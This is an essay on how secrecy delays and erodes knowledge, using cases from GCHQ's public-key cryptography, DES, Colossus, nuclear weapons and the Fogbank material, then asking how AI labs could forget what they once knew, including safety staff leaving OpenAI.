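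A registry needs a clear definition of a trial. A drug trial has a start date, a written plan and one main measure, and it takes months or years. A lab may run thousands of small experiments on a single model, and its researchers often don't know in advance what they are looking for. Registering every experiment would produce a mass of entries that nobody would read. Labs run far fewer pre-release tests for dangerous abilities, and they usually plan them in advance. A lab could register each of these tests with its pass mark before running it, and outsiders could then see which results were missing from the system card.

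## What came of keeping research secret for decades?

DuPont's files became public only because a court ordered the company to hand them over. The American and British governments also keep research secret for decades, but they have rules for eventually releasing much of it. Historians can then compare what researchers working in secret knew with what outsiders worked out independently, which nobody can yet do for an AI lab.

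### How governments release secrets

In the United States, most of the rules for declassification, the official lifting of secrecy from a document or fact, come from an executive order that President Barack Obama signed in 2009. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2010) automatically declassifies records of permanent historical value on 31 December of the year they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Records about the attacks of 11 September 2001 reach that date at the end of 2026. The Public Interest Declassification Board scheduled a public meeting for January 2026 to press for openness about them.

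An agency can keep some information secret for longer if it gets approval in advance, including information about intelligence sources, cryptography and weapons of mass destruction. ISOO (2026), the office that oversees classification, lists the agencies with exemptions at 25, 50 and 75 years. The order nevertheless introduced the principle that no record may stay classified indefinitely, according to the White House's *21st Century Government*.

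People can also ask an agency to review a particular record. If it refuses, they can appeal to a panel of experts and senior officials, whose procedures changed in August 2026 (ISOO, *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, 2026). For intelligence, Congress makes the final decision in some procedures and the president in others, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). A president can also have records declassified well ahead of schedule. In July 2026 Donald Trump said that one of his officials, Bill Pulte, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes a former official who feared that careless releases could get people killed.

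Nuclear weapons data come under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act. Information about how to design or make these weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if no official has classified it. It has no release date and normally stays secret until the Department of Energy decides otherwise. Since 1998, trained reviewers have had to read old government files page by page unless an agency certifies that the files are highly unlikely to contain such data. A few sentences about weapons can therefore delay the release of many harmless papers.

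British departments must transfer historically valuable records to the National Archives after 20 years (formerly 30). Officials first check the files for sensitive material, and a department can keep a file longer with approval. The intelligence agencies have blanket approval to do this, and the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to them. GCHQ, which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect British ones, can therefore largely decide when to reveal its history.

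### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. James Ellis worked in the part of GCHQ that protected British communications. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalled that managing vast numbers of keys was a problem for the armed forces. Like everyone else, he assumed that every secure system needed a shared secret.

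A wartime report from Bell Telephone changed Ellis's mind. Its unknown author had suggested that the person receiving a phone call could add noise to the line and then subtract it, since they knew what they had added. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, and the caller would need no secret. In January 1970 Ellis proved that a similar approach could in theory protect written messages.

Simon Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, explains public-key cryptography with padlocks. Bob sends Alice an open padlock and keeps the only key. Alice puts her message in a box and locks it with the padlock. Only Bob can then open the box, even if other people have seen the padlock.

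Ellis could not find a practical mathematical padlock, but his colleague Clifford Cocks did. Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, relied on the fact that anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but it is very hard to work out which primes gave a particular product. The receiver chooses two primes, P and Q, and reveals only their product, N. The sender turns the message M into a coded number C:

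C = M^N mod N

Here "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. With the small primes 5 and 7, N is 35. The message 3 becomes 12, because 3^35 leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 35. The receiver decodes it with the number 11, which works because 11 × 35 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (5 − 1) × (7 − 1) = 24. The result, 12^11 mod 35, is 3, the original message. Someone who doesn't know the primes cannot calculate the 24 and so cannot find the 11. It is easy to split 35 into 5 and 7, but nobody has a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer when N has many hundreds of digits.

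Two months later, Malcolm Williamson described another method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). He then found a simpler one, which lets two people agree on a secret number while others listen. They openly choose a base x and a large number q. One of them picks a secret number a and sends x^a mod q, and the other picks b and sends x^b mod q. Each raises the number they receive to the power of their own secret, so both end up with x^(ab) mod q. Williamson didn't write up this method until August 1976.

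Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford knew nothing about this work, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. They presented the general idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976, and that November they published the simpler method that Williamson had also found. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described essentially the same method as Cocks, which became known as RSA after their initials. GCHQ revealed its part only in December 1997, when it put Ellis's history online a few days after his death. Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

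Secrecy therefore kept the general idea from outsiders for six years and five months, and RSA for three years and four months. It then hid the history of both for more than 20 years. Ellis thought cryptographers should normally reveal such secrets only once there was clearly nothing more to gain from keeping them. But the methods were public by 1977, so the later silence seems to have protected only the fact that GCHQ had known them.

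GCHQ seems to have gained little from its lead. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that its mathematicians missed the significance of their discovery. Soldiers get their keys through a chain of command and rarely need to write securely to strangers, whereas businesses and private citizens do. He also points out that GCHQ did not think of digital signatures, which let a reader check who sent a message. His claim that GCHQ did not see its work as a way to manage keys is less convincing, since Ellis started from that problem. Publication in 1970 might not have brought secure online shopping much sooner. Robert Hannigan, then GCHQ's director, noted in his 2016 speech *Front doors and strong locks* that the high cost of computing held back early development.

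Secrecy also meant that only a few people could look for weaknesses. Williamson acknowledged that his first method was secure only if nobody found a good way to solve the eavesdropper's problem. After 1976, mathematicians everywhere could attack the new schemes. They found serious weaknesses in one based on a puzzle called the knapsack problem, a scheme GCHQ had not thought of.

These dates measure the delay only for ideas that outsiders eventually had. Hannigan published a second 1970 paper by Ellis, on analogue signals, and described it as a direction that cryptography never took. He thought researchers might want to revisit it. If the idea proves useful, secrecy will have delayed it by at least 46 years.

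### A safeguard without an explanation

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM developed a cipher with advice from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and in 1977 it became a national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The full algorithm was public but the reasons for its design were not.

The design was meant to resist an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, each time mixing in part of a secret key. An attacker who follows one message through the rounds soon gets lost, because they don't know the key. But if they encrypt two messages and follow the difference between them, the key cancels out:

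(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The symbol ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. In this formula, a and b are matching pieces of the two messages and k is a piece of the key. Each round also passes the bits through small look-up tables called S-boxes. If a table is badly chosen, a given difference between two inputs will very often produce one particular difference between the outputs. An attacker with enough pairs of messages can detect such patterns and use them to work out the key.

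IBM's designers knew about this attack by 1974 and chose the tables to defeat it. For any given input difference, they allowed no more than eight of the 32 possible pairs, or one in four, to produce the same output difference. A pattern that passed through ten tables would therefore hold for at most about one pair in a million (4^10). An attacker needs a pattern that passes through considerably more tables.

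Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained the silence in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The attack worked against many ciphers, and publishing the design rules would have revealed it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the rules secret to preserve an American advantage over other countries. Many people suspected that the tables hid a "trap door". They had some reason to distrust the NSA, which had tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, according to an article carried by SolarSPELL. The two sides settled on 56 bits, which gave an attacker only 1/256 as many keys to try as 64 bits would have.

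Outsiders rediscovered the attack gradually. The cryptographer Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon developed it much further. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* describes how they broke a version of DES reduced to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. They later estimated that breaking the full cipher would require getting the victim's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

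The secret had lasted about 16 years, and Coppersmith published IBM's account four years later. People who used DES were protected all that time without knowing why, but the attack succeeded against FEAL, which the Japanese company NTT had introduced in the 1980s, and against several other ciphers. An engineer who distrusted IBM's tables and replaced them with random ones would have made DES weaker. An AI lab that releases a safeguard without explaining the reasons for it leaves other developers open to the same mistakes.

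### Colossus

During the Second World War, engineers led by Tommy Flowers at the British Post Office built Colossus, an electronic computer that helped break the cipher used by the German high command. The first started work at Bletchley Park in early 1944, and ten were running by the end of the war. The authorities then dismantled most of them. GCHQ kept two, which it scrapped around 1960, and Flowers burned his drawings on orders.

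American engineers invented an electronic computer, ENIAC, without drawing on Colossus. They unveiled it in February 1946, and for decades most people thought it was the first. The British government released photographs of Colossus only in 1975. Until then, its builders could not cite it to win support for new machines. Flowers reportedly failed to get a loan from the Bank of England because he could not reveal that he had already built a computer like the one he proposed. Some of the experience still passed to civilian work. Max Newman, who had led the section that used Colossus, set up a computing laboratory at the University of Manchester, where in 1948 engineers ran the first program stored in a computer's electronic memory.

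The engineer Tony Sale began rebuilding Colossus in 1993, working from eight wartime photographs and some fragments of circuit diagrams that engineers had kept against the rules. Flowers and other surviving engineers helped him from memory, and one of them, Arnold Lynch, redesigned the tape reader he had worked on during the war. In 1996 the NSA released reports by Americans who had served at Bletchley Park, which gave Sale's team a much better idea of what the machine had done. A basic version was working that June, and the team completed a full reconstruction in 2007.

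Sale's project depended heavily on luck. He had diagrams only because not every engineer had obeyed orders. If he had started ten years later, he could not have asked Flowers anything, because Flowers died in 1998.

### Nuclear weapons

On 12 August 1945, six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published some of its atomic bomb research in a report by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, wanted scientists to be free to discuss what was in the Smyth Report, but nothing beyond it. Smyth could include basic science and facts that other scientists already knew or could easily work out. He left out most of the engineering, chemistry and metallurgy, which led many readers to think the bomb was almost entirely the work of physicists.

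Later changes to the Smyth Report could also give information away. Officials removed a sentence about a production problem from one edition. Soviet translators reportedly compared the editions and noticed the deletion, from which they could infer that the problem mattered. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, but it also had spies inside the American project, so nobody can say how much the report helped.

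In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to learn how much protection the remaining secrecy gave. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) describes the project, known as the Nth Country Experiment. Livermore chose three physicists with doctorates who knew nothing about weapons and asked them to design an atomic bomb using only unclassified sources. To test an idea, they described the test in writing, and experienced bomb designers they never met sent back calculated results. They finished in 1967, after three years of part-time work. A designer at Livermore told them their bomb would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

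The three physicists had advantages that the first bomb designers lacked. They knew that a bomb could work, they got reliable answers to their test requests, and they did not have to make anything. Nautilus concludes that the real obstacle for a new nuclear power is getting the plutonium or enriched uranium. The physicists' result is compatible with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument about tacit knowledge, because a good design on paper does not give anyone the skill to build it. The physicists' four-page bibliography is still classified, although their sources were public. That may be sensible, because a list of the most useful sources could save someone else a lot of work.

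Much of the wartime research stayed in closed archives for 75 years. For the anniversary of Trinity, the first nuclear test, scientists at Los Alamos and other laboratories wrote 46 papers for a classified journal, and 23 of them appeared in an open journal in 2021. Spivey (2026) reports in *An academic approach* that a later project on early fusion research produced 35 papers, of which 14 became public.

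*The Manhattan Project Nuclear Science and Technology Development at Los Alamos*, the physicist Mark Chadwick's introduction to the 2021 collection, describes what researchers learned from the archives. An old patent settled a long dispute over who had thought of part of the Trinity bomb's design. Another paper traced a technique that engineers now use to simulate shock waves back to 1944, apparently to the British physicist Rudolf Peierls. Scientists also analysed debris from Trinity with modern instruments and raised their estimate of the explosion's power from 21 kilotons to 24.8, give or take two. Readers without a security clearance cannot check the historical papers against all the files they draw on, but because the files survived, people with access could correct mistakes that had stood for decades.

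### How much difference did secrecy make?

| Secret knowledge | Time until outsiders had it | Further time until the history came out | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography: general idea | 6 years 5 months (January 1970 to June 1976) | 21 years 6 months (to December 1997) | The original papers |
| Public-key cryptography: RSA | 3 years 4 months (November 1973 to April 1977) | 20 years 8 months (to December 1997) | The original note |
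| Differential cryptanalysis | About 16 years (1974 to 1990) | About 4 years (to 1994) | The design rules and a designer willing to explain them |
| Large electronic computer | About 2 years (early 1944 to February 1946) | About 29 years (to 1975) | A few photographs, fragments of diagrams and people's memories |
| Atomic bomb | About 4 years (1945 to the Soviet test in 1949, with help from spies) | Partly published in 1945, more in 2021, some still secret | Large closed archives |

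Secrecy about Colossus worked during the war, because Germany went on using the cipher. The NSA probably also benefited from 16 years in which most cipher designers did not know about differential cryptanalysis, though outsiders cannot confirm that it used the method against anyone. GCHQ had a shorter lead and is not known to have made much use of it. Secrecy about the atomic bomb did not prevent other countries from building one, but may have slowed them down.

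How long a secret was kept had little to do with how well its records survived. GCHQ waited almost 28 years to reveal Ellis's discovery and still had the original papers. Colossus was secret for only a few years longer, but the people who rebuilt it had to work out much of the design from scraps because the government had ordered the drawings destroyed, although locking them away would have protected the secret just as well.

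These are famous cases that governments or participants chose to reveal, so they are a poor guide to how long secrets usually last. Nobody can count the discoveries that are still secret and that no outsider has made independently.

### No release date for AI labs

Companies do not have to release their research after 25 years, or ever. Trade secret law protects information for as long as a company takes care to keep it secret, and a company may usually destroy old files unless a law or court forbids it. Labs in California must keep redacted text for five years, but they never have to make it public.

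Some knowledge about AI models is now becoming a state secret too. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Labs take part voluntarily, and nondisclosure rules cover the government's testing (CyberScoop, *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*). If an agency classifies a test result in 2026 and the record has permanent historical value, it will be declassified on 31 December 2051 unless an exemption applies. The lab has no such deadline for releasing its own records of how the model behaved.

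Nobody seems to have made a detailed proposal for automatic declassification at AI labs. The nearest existing arrangements are voluntary and limited. Google DeepMind reportedly delays strategic papers by six months, without promising to publish them afterwards. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released the weights of an older model, Grok 2.5, and Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months. But outsiders cannot tell from a model's weights what its developer learned while making it.

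A lab could go further by setting a release date when it first withholds a finding. It could deposit the full text with an archive or regulator and publish a hash, a short code computed from the file, so that readers could later check that nobody had altered it. The archive would release the text on that date unless the lab convinced an outside panel that it was still dangerous. Instructions for making a biological weapon would need an indefinite exemption, similar to the one for nuclear weapons data. The two engineers' page about a faulty grader could probably come out within months.

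Twenty-five years would be far too long for most AI research. DeepSeek's quick response to OpenAI's o1 suggests that a long delay may protect little except a company's reputation. A delay of two or three years would still let a lab profit from its work, and many of the people who understood the file would still be available to explain it. With a fixed release date, however, employees may write less in a file because they know outsiders will read it. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring labs to deposit original test records and incident logs, which staff create for their own use, along with any report written for the archive.

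## How can an organisation forget how to do something it once did?

An archive that opens after two or three years is useful only if someone can still act on its files. An organisation can lose that ability even if it keeps some of its files and continues to employ experts in the field. The best-known case is Fogbank, a secret material that a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made for nuclear warheads until about 1989. When the government needed more in the 2000s, the plant could no longer make it.

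### Fogbank

American submarines carry a warhead called the W76 on their Trident missiles. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began a programme to keep these warheads in service for several more decades. The work required a fresh supply of the material Fogbank. Arms Control Wonk (2008) quotes the head of the company that ran the Oak Ridge plant, who said that Fogbank's composition, its use in the weapon and how it was made were all classified, so no university or ordinary manufacturer could have preserved the skill of making it.

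*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, is the fullest public account of how the National Nuclear Security Administration lost its knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads. The agency had kept few records of the process when it made the material in the 1980s, and almost everyone with production expertise had retired or left. The old factory was also gone, except for a small pilot plant that had made samples for testing.

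NNSA knew from the start that this was one of the biggest risks to the programme. It planned to open a new factory by March 2005, which would give its staff two years to relearn the process before they had to deliver. In the meantime they would practise in the pilot plant, and the agency would look into a substitute that was easier to make.

NNSA considered a substitute for Fogbank in 2000 but soon dropped the idea. Computer models could not yet show that another material would work in exactly the same way, and the Navy preferred a material already proven in nuclear tests. NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

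The pilot plant ran until 2003, when NNSA moved its funding to more urgent programmes. After work resumed in 2004, staff learned that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality, but they did less of this work than NNSA had planned. The new factory opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility at the site in 30 years, and NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. The manager of the warhead programme had no authority over the construction and could not settle the dispute.

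In March 2007 NNSA discovered that the final batches of Fogbank were faulty. It declared a "Code Blue", which made the material a priority for its laboratories and factories, but they could not solve the problem in time. NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late.

Scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory later explained the fault in the laboratory's journal. The raw material contained an impurity, and the original purification process left some of it behind. This residue slightly changed the material's structure, and a later stage of production depended on that change. Nobody had documented, tested or controlled this effect. The modern process removed more of the impurity, which made the Fogbank worse. The team then worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added it in a separate step and monitored the amount.

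The first makers could not have passed this information on, because they did not know everything their method relied on. Even with a complete set of instructions and an interview with every engineer before retirement, NNSA would probably still have missed the impurity. Chemical analyses of the old ingredients, or a few stored samples, might have revealed it much sooner. The new team noticed that its failures resembled some that the original scientists had noted, so at least part of the record of early mistakes must have survived. That record was probably more useful than a tidy recipe would have been.

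GAO put the cost of the problems at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million on fixing production and $23 million on a substitute, which it began to develop in earnest in 2007. The other $24 million kept the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles the warheads, on standby for a year. The $69 million is less than 3% of the $2.7 billion that NNSA estimated for the whole programme in 2006, but it excludes the cost of building the new factory. The Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads while it waited. NNSA promised to catch up by producing warheads faster, which left less room for further mistakes.

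### Did the agency really forget?

NNSA denied this in a list of questions and answers issued in August 2009, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reproduces in full. NNSA said that it "did not lose the recipe for Fogbank or forget how to produce it". It said that it had closed the factory in the early 1990s, before anyone planned to refurbish the W76, and had then met the difficulties expected when starting any complex production line. It conceded that many experienced staff had retired, which "further complicated the task", and said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old.

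The denial may be true of the written recipe. GAO reported that there were few records, not that there were none, and no recipe would have mentioned the impurity. But NNSA does seem to have forgotten how to produce the material, because an organisation that has the instructions but cannot get the result has lost the ability. NNSA's own plan set aside two years to relearn the process, and in 2007 it still could not make usable Fogbank, despite a new factory and a top-priority effort.

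Forgetting created a difficult task, but bad management also contributed to the delay by using up the time that NNSA had set aside for it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that GAO's findings pointed to poor planning and managerial incompetence, and the findings do support this. The factory and the warhead were each about a year late. If the factory had opened on time, the team would have had another year to find the impurity.

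Supporters of an entirely new warhead also cited Fogbank as proof that the country could not go on repairing old ones. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, written by a critic of that proposal, uses the Los Alamos article to argue the opposite, that existing programmes were good enough because the government only had to give the problem some emphasis. The recovery was harder than this suggests. NNSA still had a pilot plant, several weapons laboratories and examples of the finished product inside its warheads, yet it succeeded only about eight years after the programme began.

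### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

Fogbank was only one ingredient, but MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that a long halt in weapons work could partly "uninvent" the whole bomb. Their argument assumes that building one takes tacit skill as well as published physics, and that people learn this skill through practice, usually alongside someone who already has it. They thought the physics was too widespread to disappear, but that after a halt of perhaps two generations, the last people with the skill might have died without successors.

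MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the article, gives the evidence at length, some of it from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. By April 1943, physicists understood the bomb well enough to give new recruits a course of lectures on it. Eugene Wigner advised the physicist Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because he thought putting a bomb together would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plans called for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The physicists had been largely right about the physics, but they had underestimated the many practical problems of building a working bomb.

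MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former members of the American weapons laboratories. By then designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that the programs could not replace judgement. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the energy the explosion released. One designer had tried to write a secret textbook containing everything he knew, but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". A newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s the country had only about 50 to 70 experienced designers.

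Factories relied on judgement too. Workers making a cruise missile warhead had to decide at one stage whether a metal surface was clean enough, and no instrument did this as well as the human eye. Every month, for each type of weapon, factories sent one laboratory 150 to 200 reports of parts with small scratches or nicks, and designers there decided which flaws mattered.

The designers had an interest in saying all this. Some were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, and it helped their case if only experienced people who kept testing could be trusted with the weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi recognised the problem and looked for evidence that did not depend on designers' opinions, by examining what had happened when other countries tried to copy an American bomb.

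In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet team decided to copy it, which seemed safer than relying on their own design. It still took them four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. The team's leader asked for 70 people but needed many times that number, and he later said they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. More than 20 scientists from Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, but Britain's copy still took five years. They knew what the finished bomb should be like but did not always know how to make the parts.

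These comparisons are suggestive, but they don't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. Both countries had to build an industry to produce plutonium, the Soviet Union had just been devastated by war, and British weapons scientists had to compete with other government departments for skilled staff. Some of the delay would have occurred even if Los Alamos had sent its best engineers to help. MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge that every later nuclear power appears to have succeeded with its first test. This counts against the strongest version of their argument, since countries without the necessary skills should have failed more often.

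Mackenzie and Spinardi also qualify their argument that the ability to build nuclear weapons could be lost. Anyone who started again would know that a bomb is possible and roughly how hard it is to make. Nuclear power stations and other military industries would keep some of the relevant skills alive. In their newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they accept that someone prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly, but point out that Iraq bought much of its equipment abroad and still needed time to learn how to use it. The argument is therefore convincing for modern warheads, which work only within narrow limits, and much less so for a simple bomb.

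Events since 1995 have not tested the prediction, because practice at the American laboratories changed but did not stop. The United States ended underground testing in 1992. In a 2012 article, Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke described the laboratories' response as a kind of repair. Weapons scientists could no longer prove their expertise by exploding a bomb, so they rebuilt its credibility on computer simulation, smaller experiments and regular inspection of ageing warheads.

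Sims's work is good evidence that the skill need not disappear when testing ends. A community of experts can change what it practises, train newcomers in the new methods and continue to function. But MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing about a complete halt with no new generation of designers, which has not happened in any country with a large arsenal. It is also unclear whether designers who have never seen a test have judgement as good as their predecessors', because designers used to learn from tests when they were wrong and may not find out without them.

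### Measuring how fast experience fades

Economists have tried to measure forgetting in ordinary factories. Workers usually need fewer hours to build each ship or aircraft as they gain experience. The simplest way to measure a factory's experience is to count everything it has ever made, but this assumes that it never forgets. A better model lets old experience fade:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

K(t) is the stock of experience in month t, and q(t) is the number of units the factory makes that month. λ (lambda) is the share of last month's experience that survives, from 0 to 1. If λ is 1, the factory keeps all its experience and K is its total output to date. If λ is 0.9, it loses a tenth of its experience every month and needs new production to keep K from falling. Researchers estimate λ by finding the value that best explains how many hours of work, or how much labour and equipment, each unit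 required.

Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple applied this model in 1990 to the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. They estimated that λ was about 0.75 a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped work for a year would keep only about 3% of its experience. They also found that yards that opened later started out more productive, apparently because they had learned from the earlier ones, but once a yard was running, it did not seem to benefit from what the others were learning.

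Later work suggests that the yards forgot much more slowly. In 2007 Peter Thompson estimated the rate of forgetting again and found that the yards lost only about 4% to 6% of their experience a month. Both estimates describe the same wartime programme, so the difference suggests that the result depends on the method. A yard's productivity also changes when it gets new cranes or switches to another type of ship, and an analyst who does not allow for this can mistake the change for learning or forgetting. Thompson had shown in 2001 that part of the yards' apparent learning came from new equipment.

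Lanier Benkard (2000) studied Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner, using records of how many hours of work each aircraft took. When orders fell in the mid-1970s, Lockheed slowed production, and the hours per aircraft went up. If Lockheed had kept everything it learned, the hours should not have risen, because its total experience of building the aircraft was still growing. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its experience a month, or 39% a year. He thought staff turnover was an important cause, since the company laid off workers when production slowed and moved others into unfamiliar jobs. Experience with one version of the aircraft was also only partly useful for building another.

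| Study | Product | Share of experience kept each month (λ) | Share left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues (1990) | Liberty ships | About 0.75 | 3% |
| Thompson (2007) | Liberty ships | About 0.95 | 54% |
| Benkard (2000) | L-1011 airliner | About 0.96 | 61% |

How much experience a factory keeps depends heavily on λ. Suppose it makes ten units a month for years. Its experience eventually stops growing, because it loses as much each month as it gains, and K settles at q/(1 − λ). If λ is 0.75, this is 10/0.25 = 40 units, or four months' work, even if the factory has made thousands of units. If λ is 0.95, K settles at 10/0.05 = 200 units, or 20 months' work.

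Now suppose the factory closes for a year. With no new output, K is multiplied by λ twelve times:

40 × 0.75^12 ≈ 1.3

200 × 0.95^12 ≈ 108

The factory that forgets more reopens with only one unit's worth of experience, while the other keeps more than half of its experience. If each doubling of experience cuts the hours per unit by 20%, a typical figure for aircraft, the first factory would need about three times as many hours per unit as before it closed, and the second about 22% more. A manager might keep the first factory running at a loss to avoid that setback, but could close the second and accept a slow restart.

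The formula is only a rough guide to a case like Fogbank. The estimates come mostly from factories that were still producing, so they may not hold for one that closes completely and loses its staff at once. They also measure efficiency, and a shipyard that has forgotten half of what it knew can still build a ship, but more slowly. The Fogbank team knew most of the process but could not make a usable product, because it was missing one fact that everything else depended on. The formula counts every unit of experience equally, so it cannot represent a gap of that kind.

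### Keeping skills alive

The American weapons laboratories began to worry about lost knowledge in the 1990s, when testing had ended and many designers were nearing retirement. They have since tried several ways to preserve it. Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of warheads, recorded video interviews with veterans. An interview can capture the reasons for a decision, which a technical drawing leaves out, and the interviewer can ask about mistakes that nobody put in a report. But interviewees can pass on only what they know and can put into words. The designer who failed to write his textbook would probably have struggled in an interview too, and nobody could have told an interviewer about the Fogbank impurity.

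Archives are better at keeping details that seemed unimportant at the time. The National Security Research Center at Los Alamos is a classified library that holds blueprints of the first atomic weapons and scientists' handwritten notebooks (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2020). Staff in six digitising laboratories copy material that goes back to the 1940s. Digitising protects fragile paper and makes a large collection easier to search, but it doesn't add anything the original documents left out. MacKenzie quotes a weapons specialist who said documentation had "never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication".

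The plutonium cores of American warheads, called pits, offer a rough test of how far records can help. The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made them until 1989, when production stopped after a federal raid over environmental crimes. The government gave the job to Los Alamos in 1996. Los Alamos received boxes of Rocky Flats records and had staff who had worked with plutonium for decades, but it didn't produce its first pit approved for the arsenal until 2007. This shows that a team with the documents and closely related experience can still need many years to restore production. It doesn't prove that the records were poor, because money, safety rules and old buildings caused some of the delay. Los Alamos made about 30 of these pits, then stopped, and didn't complete another for the arsenal until October 2024.

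The laboratories also train successors while experienced people are still there to teach them. Los Alamos runs a course of several years for new designers, and Sandia has had a programme for weapons interns since 1998. In 2015 Congress told NNSA to exercise every skill needed to design and produce a warhead, even if the country had not ordered a new one. The purpose was partly to pass those skills to younger staff. Such rehearsal follows from MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument because it keeps up the practice through which people acquire tacit knowledge. It also reveals gaps in the records, when people try to follow instructions they did not write, while someone may still be able to fill them.

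There is little evidence that these programmes work. Nobody has compared similar factories with and without them, and success is hard to observe because it means that a crisis didn't happen years later. The Fogbank case gives some support to rehearsal. GAO found that even limited work in the pilot plant taught staff which techniques affected quality, and concluded that NNSA had missed chances to learn more. NNSA had cut the pilot plant's funding in favour of work with a nearer deadline, which is a constant danger for any programme whose benefits may be a decade away.

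Rehearsal is expensive, though. Pantex spent $24 million on standby in a single year, more than NNSA spent repairing Fogbank production. Pantex is a much larger operation than the Fogbank factory, so the comparison is crude, but it suggests that closing the factory in the 1990s may have been reasonable. Keeping detailed records, samples of each ingredient and a pilot plant in occasional use would have cost far less than running a full factory with nothing to make.

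An organisation may also record the lessons of a failure but not act on them. GAO made six recommendations to NNSA in its 2009 audit and eventually closed two of them as not implemented. One was to set realistic schedules with time for unexpected technical problems, and the other was to have the managers who build new factories coordinate with those who will depend on the factories. GAO found the same weaknesses in several later warhead programmes.

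## What could AI labs themselves forget?

An AI lab can lose its experienced staff, as the Fogbank plant did. It can also switch off an old model, fail to record how it trained a new one, or come to rely on code that an AI agent wrote and no employee fully understands. The evidence for these losses is uneven. Outside researchers have certainly lost the use of old models, and Anthropic has admitted that it did not know about many faults in its own training. It is harder to show that a lab has forgotten something it once knew, because the lab would have to notice the loss and disclose it.

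### When safety researchers leave

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. More researchers left that summer, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee who had refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement, estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the long-term safety of highly capable AI and that only about 16 remained by August (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). OpenAI did not confirm these figures, and Kokotajlo had left in April, so they are one well-informed person's estimate.

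The effect on the company's knowledge depends on how many people shared each piece of it. Suppose chance alone decided which 14 of the 30 left. If only one person knew about a particular fault, the chance that OpenAI lost that person was 14/30, or 47%. If two people knew, the chance of losing both was

(14/30) × (13/29) ≈ 21%

and if four people knew, the chance of losing all of them was about 4%. Telling a few more colleagues therefore protects knowledge well, provided that people leave independently. It protects less if they all belong to one team, because teammates often leave for the same reasons or follow each other to a new employer.

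Some of the Superalignment researchers who stayed at OpenAI moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects, so some of the team's work continued after it was disbanded. Those who joined competitors took their experience with them, which was a loss to OpenAI but not necessarily to AI safety.

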